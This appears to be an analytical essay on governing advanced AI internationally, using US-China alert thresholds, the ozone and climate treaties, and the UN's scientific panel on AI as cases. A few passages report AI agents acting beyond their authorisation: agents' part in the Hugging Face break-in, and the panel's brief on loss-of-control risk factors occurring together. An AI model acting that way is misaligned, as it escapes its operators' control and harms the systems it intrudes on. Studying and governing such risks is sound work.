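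Even if the channel is working, the two sides need to agree on when to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that it isn't clear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He thinks a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July break-in would have fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

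Negotiators can choose this threshold, so it is much easier to agree on than the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable, which scientists would have to discover. But a state that secretly crosses the threshold won't automatically suffer a disaster, so fear of disaster won't enforce the rule. The same is true of limits on computing power. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, finds that South Korean law, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all use a figure near $10^{26}$ operations to identify the most advanced models. States could use a shared figure to determine which models a rule covers, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous at that level.

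### Dangers both sides recognise

American and Chinese officials and experts have more in common when they discuss particular dangers. GCSP lists four that recur in the policies of many governments: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't reliably control, which it calls the most debated. Bessent has suggested similar subjects for the talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that they include uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

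Keeping such capabilities from terrorists avoids many of the obstacles in the theory. Neither state has to give up its place in the race, and neither expects to gain from the other's failure. Each also gets much of the benefit of its own safeguards. In the threshold game, a state whose own unit of restraint saved it more than 1 would give that unit without a treaty. Agreement is therefore easiest where states already have good reasons to act alone, but a treaty would add most where they lack those reasons, as with slowing the race itself.

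At a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI experts rejected the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But The Free Press Journal reports that he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development, and he wanted incident reporting to be compulsory. He urged the Chinese and US governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents to report.

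Gao's exception covers much of what Western researchers mean by loss of control, so the disagreement is partly about when such systems will exist and how to recognise them. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This problem of the unknown threshold affects a narrow rule as much as a broad one.

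There is more historical precedent for keeping a technology from others than for mutual restraint. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Major powers have also not accepted inspections as intrusive as those they support for smaller states. AI may be especially hard to inspect where it provides cyber weapons, because these lose most of their value once a rival knows what they are.

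Emery-Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for such technologies combines limits on their spread with rules on their use, as in the nuclear regime. Bessent's proposals about terrorists and the reported understanding on military decisions would both fit this approach, but a shared limit on how capable American and Chinese models may become would not. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't conclude that such a limit is impossible, and they think it is too early to say which approach is most feasible for AI. McGuire is more pessimistic about the near future and thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows.

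## Whether panels and treaties can keep up with the science

Before a new finding about a danger can change any rule, experts have to review it, governments have to agree on what to do about it, and the new rule has to become binding. States have managed this best in protecting the ozone layer, an effort that supporters of an AI treaty often cite as a model.

### From a hole over Antarctica to a phase-out

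In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. States adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It set no limits on CFCs, but the parties promised to cooperate on research and could add limits later in separate protocols.

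Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station had been thinning sharply every spring. No computer model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, and others blamed unusual air movements or the solar cycle.

States signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying from Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole to test competing explanations for it. The treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and later halve it. Data from the flights strongly implicated chlorine, and in March 1988 a panel of scientists convened by NASA concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was the main cause of the hole.

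The protocol requires its parties to reconsider the limits at least every four years, after expert panels have assessed the latest evidence on the atmosphere, environmental effects and substitutes. The parties can then adjust the limit on any chemical already on the protocol's list, by a two-thirds majority if they try and fail to reach consensus. An adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it, and doesn't need to be ratified. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

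The parties used both methods when they met in London in June 1990. Their adjustment replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and took effect about eight months later. Their amendment, which covered additional chemicals, took effect after 25 months. In 1992 another adjustment brought the CFC deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

Even with this fast procedure, a binding phase-out came three years after the NASA group's finding. The delay did limited damage because CFCs build up over decades and the chemicals did not change during the negotiations.

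### How settled the science was in 1987

Scientists were unsure how badly CFCs would damage the ozone layer when countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, although people often say the treaty worked because the science was clear. In 1979, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 the estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the protocol imposed real costs to prevent theoretical dangers. He also recalled that the negotiators deliberately left the unexplained Antarctic hole out of their discussions, though it probably added to public pressure on them.

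Scientists did agree on how CFCs could destroy ozone. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to a large international assessment from 1986, which gave every delegation the same account of the problem. The delegations still had to bargain over the size of the cuts. The United States had wanted up to 95%, and the European Community had preferred a cap on production. The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut was a compromise, and it was too small to stop chlorine from accumulating.

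Cost mattered at least as much. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein cites an official American estimate from the time that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. By the break-even rule, it was worth signing if the probability that the theory was right exceeded

$$\frac{21}{3575} \approx 0.6\%.$$

If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been $1,373 billion, so the break-even probability would still have been only 1.5%. These estimates rely on long projections of CFC use and skin cancer, and could be far too high. But even if the treaty's benefits were a tenth of the estimate, a government that gave the theory a 10% chance of being right had good reason to sign.

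Some of the most useful evidence came only after states had acted, and would have been harder to get by waiting. Once companies knew that limits on CFCs were coming, they put more effort into substitutes. Parson describes how industry engineers on the Montreal Protocol's technology panels kept finding uses of CFCs that they could eliminate. This work made tighter limits cheaper.

The ozone precedent fits some AI risks better than others. Experts broadly accept that a model could help someone make a weapon and argue mainly about how much it would help, which resembles the ozone dispute of 1987. For loss of control, they also disagree about how it would happen. A more capable AI model may also be harder to give up than CFCs were, because companies found replacements for CFCs but a state may have nothing to replace the model with.

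### Growing certainty about the climate

The climate regime has the same basic parts as the ozone regime. The climate panel, the IPCC, reviews the science, and states negotiate under a framework convention. Over three decades, scientists became much more confident that people were warming the planet, but binding limits did not strengthen to match.

| IPCC report | Confidence in human influence | What states did around or after that time |
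|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more | Adopted a convention without binding cuts (1992) |
| 1995 | Evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" | Agreed on binding cuts for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
| 2001 | Main cause of recent warming: likely (above 66%) | The United States rejected Kyoto (2001) |
| 2007 | Very likely (above 90%) | Reached a non-binding accord in Copenhagen (2009) |
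| 2013 | Extremely likely (above 95%) | Let each country choose its own target in the Paris Agreement (2015) |
| 2021 | Unequivocal | Promised to "phase down" coal power, without a date (2021) |

Between 1990 and the early 2020s, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60%.

More evidence about a danger changes a government's decision only if doubt about the danger was holding it back. A government that objects to the cost, or expects its rivals to cheat, can accept every finding and still refuse to join a treaty. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. On those figures, the United States would have lost by joining even if it had been certain that the science was right. The estimate comes from one economic model, counts only American benefits and largely leaves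 out catastrophes, so it may well be too pessimistic about Kyoto.

Procedure made things worse, because Kyoto had no equivalent of the ozone adjustments and new targets needed an amendment that states had to ratify. In December 2012, the parties met in Doha and agreed on targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Treaties with a trial period

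States that don't know how a treaty will turn out can make the treaty easier to change or leave. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal predict that states will do this more when they are more uncertain about the state of the world. The paper distinguishes escape clauses, which let a state suspend its obligations in unusual circumstances without ending the treaty, from provisions such as expiry dates, which let the parties renegotiate the whole agreement.

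An invented example shows why an expiry date can help. Suppose a state thinks a treaty is equally likely to bring it a gain of 4 or a loss of 6 each year, and will know which after the first year. If the treaty binds it for 11 years, it expects to lose 1 a year, or 11 in total, so it refuses. If it can leave after a one-year trial, its expected result is

$$-1 + 0.5 \times (10 \times 4) = 19,$$

and it signs. The state's option to leave creates this value, but it also makes the treaty less dependable for everyone else. If one state's bad result is another's good one, the winner will lose its partner after a year.

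Koremenos tested the idea in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), with a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States that faced more uncertainty were more likely to limit an agreement's duration, as she had predicted. However, uncertainty is hard to measure, so the result depends partly on how she classified the agreements. The sample also contains only agreements that states reached, so it can't show how many negotiations failed because the parties were too uncertain. It also can't show whether the flexible treaties worked better than the rigid ones.

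Her best-known case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. West Germany and Italy, among others, were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how that would affect their security or their civilian nuclear industries. The negotiators agreed that the treaty would initially last 25 years from its entry into force in 1970, and that a conference would then decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 the parties made it permanent without a vote.

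The 25-year trial period made it easier for hesitant states to join, and it ended in a lasting commitment. But many of their doubts were political, such as whether their alliances would hold, and the basic way to make a bomb changed slowly enough for a trial that long to make sense. An AI treaty would need a far shorter one, like the five years that Finke proposes for a cap on computing power.

The nuclear regime has been slow to correct its failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not approve a model agreement with stronger inspections until 1997, and each state could decide whether to accept it.

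### Choosing forty scientists

AI has assessment bodies but no treaty for them to inform. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 based on their expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes. No country may have more than two members. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

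The United States requested a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 members did not record a vote. According to the UN (2026) account of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She objected to UN attempts to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

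The panel's scientists review research and have no power to regulate, so the American argument applies much better to a treaty than to the panel. But the argument shows how the United States might receive the panel's findings, because a government that rejects any UN role in AI can dismiss an inconvenient report without discussing the evidence.

Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine's delegate objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Britain asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and publish it.

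Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke negotiated for a group of 134 developing countries when states designed the panel, and that group wanted governments to have a larger role than they got. He doubts that disclosure can fully protect the panel from industry's influence. But excluding everyone from the companies would rule out many of the people who know the newest models best.

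### How they settle the text

The resolution that founded the panel set almost no rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on them, so the panel's members had to write their own. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules.

The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript from June, gives the fullest account of what the panel did. Members formed seven working groups and ranked the ones they wanted to join. Everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. The full panel met weekly, and a smaller editorial group, open to any member, handled urgent decisions. In his opening statement, co-chair Bengio did not explain what happens when members cannot agree.

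According to a general disclaimer, the preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The United Nations gave the panel a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, and the report lists subjects on which the members could not draw confident conclusions, including how far AI increases the danger of deliberately created pandemics. But readers can't tell from the disclaimer which members doubted which finding, or how many did.

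Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the Assembly that the report gives "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because members had to negotiate over the most contested findings. Consensus probably did remove some alarming claims, but it would also have removed reassuring ones that worried members rejected. A report written this way is likely to be least informative where experts disagree most, though it is not necessarily too optimistic.

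If 39 members of a panel put the probability of some disaster at 5% and one puts it at 0.1%, the strongest "at least this likely" statement that all 40 can accept is "at least 0.1%". If the dissenter instead put it at 20%, the strongest "at most" statement would be "at most 20%". Publishing every member's estimate would tell governments much more and leave the panel less to negotiate. The members would still have to define the disaster, and governments might use whichever estimate suited them.

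The International AI Safety Report relies more on its chair, who is also Bengio. Britain gave him full editorial control of the first edition (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts and could record a dissent. Ireland's representative did so in the interim report of May 2024, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". This procedure is faster than reaching consensus among 40 people, and readers learn more from a named dissent than from a general disclaimer, but the result depends heavily on one person. Since Bengio leads both bodies, governments shouldn't treat agreement between their reports as two fully independent confirmations.

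### Credibility and political acceptance

Scientists need independence from governments for their findings to be credible, but governments tend to ignore findings that they had no part in producing. The IPCC has government representatives approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for governments to disown the summary later. According to Pouget and colleagues, the whole process typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach agreement.

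Pouget and colleagues, a group that the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford brought together, concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted all at once. They therefore proposed two reports:

- a broad UN report on AI's benefits and risks, which scientists and governments would write together over several years;
- an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, which independent scientists would control and another organisation would host.

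The UN's panel covers a broad range of subjects, as in the first proposal, but scientists control the text, as in the second. They must report every year, and the UN publishes their findings without reviewing or approving them. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this combination because they feared that a scientist-led UN report would give too little attention to the risks of advanced AI and still lack the political support that comes from involving governments.

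Their first fear has some basis. Only some of the panel's seven working groups deal mainly with what advanced models can do and how they could cause harm. The others cover subjects such as education, the economy and children's safety. These matter to many governments, but work on them does little to settle the dispute about future models. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, including any chemical or biological misuse that concerns the military.

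It is much less clear whether more government involvement would have won over the United States. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, would have combined a council of 40 states with a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. An administration that rejects any UN role in AI might have objected to this design even more strongly. If it had joined a process with line-by-line approval, it could have used its position to weaken the text.

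The co-chairs defend the separation between assessing the science and deciding policy. At a July press briefing transcribed by the UN, a journalist asked whether the panel would repeat the early history of the IPCC, describing a danger for decades without effect. Bengio replied that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences, and pointed to the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. Deciding what to do is left to states, which meet at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That division is sensible, but the Dialogue, which receives the panel's assessment, can't make or enforce rules either. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, have to reconsider a binding limit when they receive an expert assessment.

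### How old the evidence gets

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, which is very fast for a review by 40 people on several continents. The report uses figures up to May 2026 and came out on 1 July. The United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

Within four months of the cut-off, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. If the next report appears for the Dialogue's meeting in May 2027, governments will be using figures that are a year old. If models' time horizons double every four months, they would have grown eightfold in that year.

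The ozone panels' four-year cycle would be far too slow to keep up with frontier AI. Reviews of this kind are still useful for questions whose answers change slowly, such as how people react to warnings or whether incident reporting works in other industries, but they are poor guides to what the latest models can do.

Legal procedure adds more delay. The table shows how long some earlier changes took to become binding once states had agreed on them.

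| Change | Procedure | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out of CFCs (1990) | Adjustment that binds all parties | 8 months |
| Limits on additional ozone-depleting chemicals (1990) | Amendment that states ratify | 25 months |
| New Kyoto targets (2012) | Amendment that states ratify | 8 years |
| Nerve agents added to the chemical weapons lists (2019) | Simplified change to a technical annex | 6 months |

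With the same four-month doubling time, horizons would quadruple during the eight months that the CFC adjustment took, and grow about 76-fold during the 25 months that the amendment took. The second figure is not reliable as a forecast, but it suggests that if states could change a treaty's thresholds only by ratification, the thresholds would be designed for models that developers had long since replaced.

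### Shorter reports

The panel publishes thematic briefs to help it keep up with the science. The first came out on 21 September 2026, 62 days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it has an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to. All three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it added that uncertainty about whether one will happen is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

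So the panel can respond to an event in two months, but it reviews existing research and can't publish a useful brief until somebody else has investigated. Oweke notes that these faster briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited. The brief described the traditional model of safeguarding AI as "unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw largely from one incident, even alongside earlier research. An embarrassing mistake in a brief could make governments trust the annual reports less.

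Members also differed in tone. On the day of the release, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that she was answering a question about people who had left AI companies and predicted human extinction. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. A brief that labelled each claim as known or extrapolated would help governments a good deal.

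Also that day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. Governments must have negotiated the text beforehand, so the brief is unlikely to have prompted it. The declaration so far asks states only to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution could help turn scientific assessments into rules, a step that is now missing for AI.

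Bengio and colleagues also updated the International AI Safety Report between two full editions, issuing a first "key update" on capabilities and risks in October 2025.

### Technical annexes

States could also divide an AI treaty into a main text that rarely changes and an annex that a technical body can revise. The main text would set out duties, such as testing models and restricting dangerous ones, while the annex would specify the tests and thresholds. Negotiators wouldn't have to foresee every new training method, and governments would know which parts of the treaty could change without their parliaments' approval.

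In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. States added such agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. States spent most of that time reaching agreement, so a quick legal procedure helps only when they already want the same change.

An annex also needs a rule for states that object to a revision. If states can opt out, those with the leading developers may do so, and the revision won't cover the models that matter most. But those states may never join a treaty that binds them to every revision. The ozone rules offer a possible compromise. Since the early 1990s, a vote on an adjustment has needed a majority of developing countries as well as a majority of the others. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers.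 But if those states were only the United States and China, a majority would require both, giving each a veto.

A veto matters less if the safer outcome is the default. States could agree that a threshold tightens automatically after a year unless they vote to keep it or, as in the MIRI draft, let a technical body tighten it immediately for a short period. An automatic rule would sometimes restrict harmless models, and a state that expected this would probably demand an easier way to leave the treaty.

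### Standing test institutes

Unlike briefs and annexes, the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up produce new test results. In November 2024, the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco. The members have run joint tests, partly to find out whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. This work is necessary for a treaty because two states can't enforce a common threshold if their testers measure it differently.

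Pouget and colleagues considered the planned network as a host for the annual report on advanced AI, and compared it with the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
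| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Some of these ratings are out of date. The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that at least one member is competent. The rating for robustness now looks too high. It was based on the assumption that a small, friendly group with a technical focus would avoid serious quarrels. Since then, the American government has dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name and turned against global governance of AI. Inclusion is still the biggest weakness, because China, which has some of the leading developers, was not a founding member.

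Institutes can work at roughly the pace of model releases. The UK institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model. But institutes depend on developers for early access and can't change international rules.

Suppose states combined all three remedies. An institute tests a new model in one month, a scientific panel reviews the result in two, states meet within three, and a revised annex takes effect six months after that, as with the chemical weapons lists. The whole path takes

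$$1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 \text{ months},$$

in which time horizons would again grow eightfold. If the panel halved its review time, the path would still take 11 months. If the notice period fell from six months to one, it would take seven, and the growth would be about 3.4-fold. Most of the time that states could save is therefore in their own procedures, and they could agree on a shorter notice period now, while scientists are still arguing about later models.
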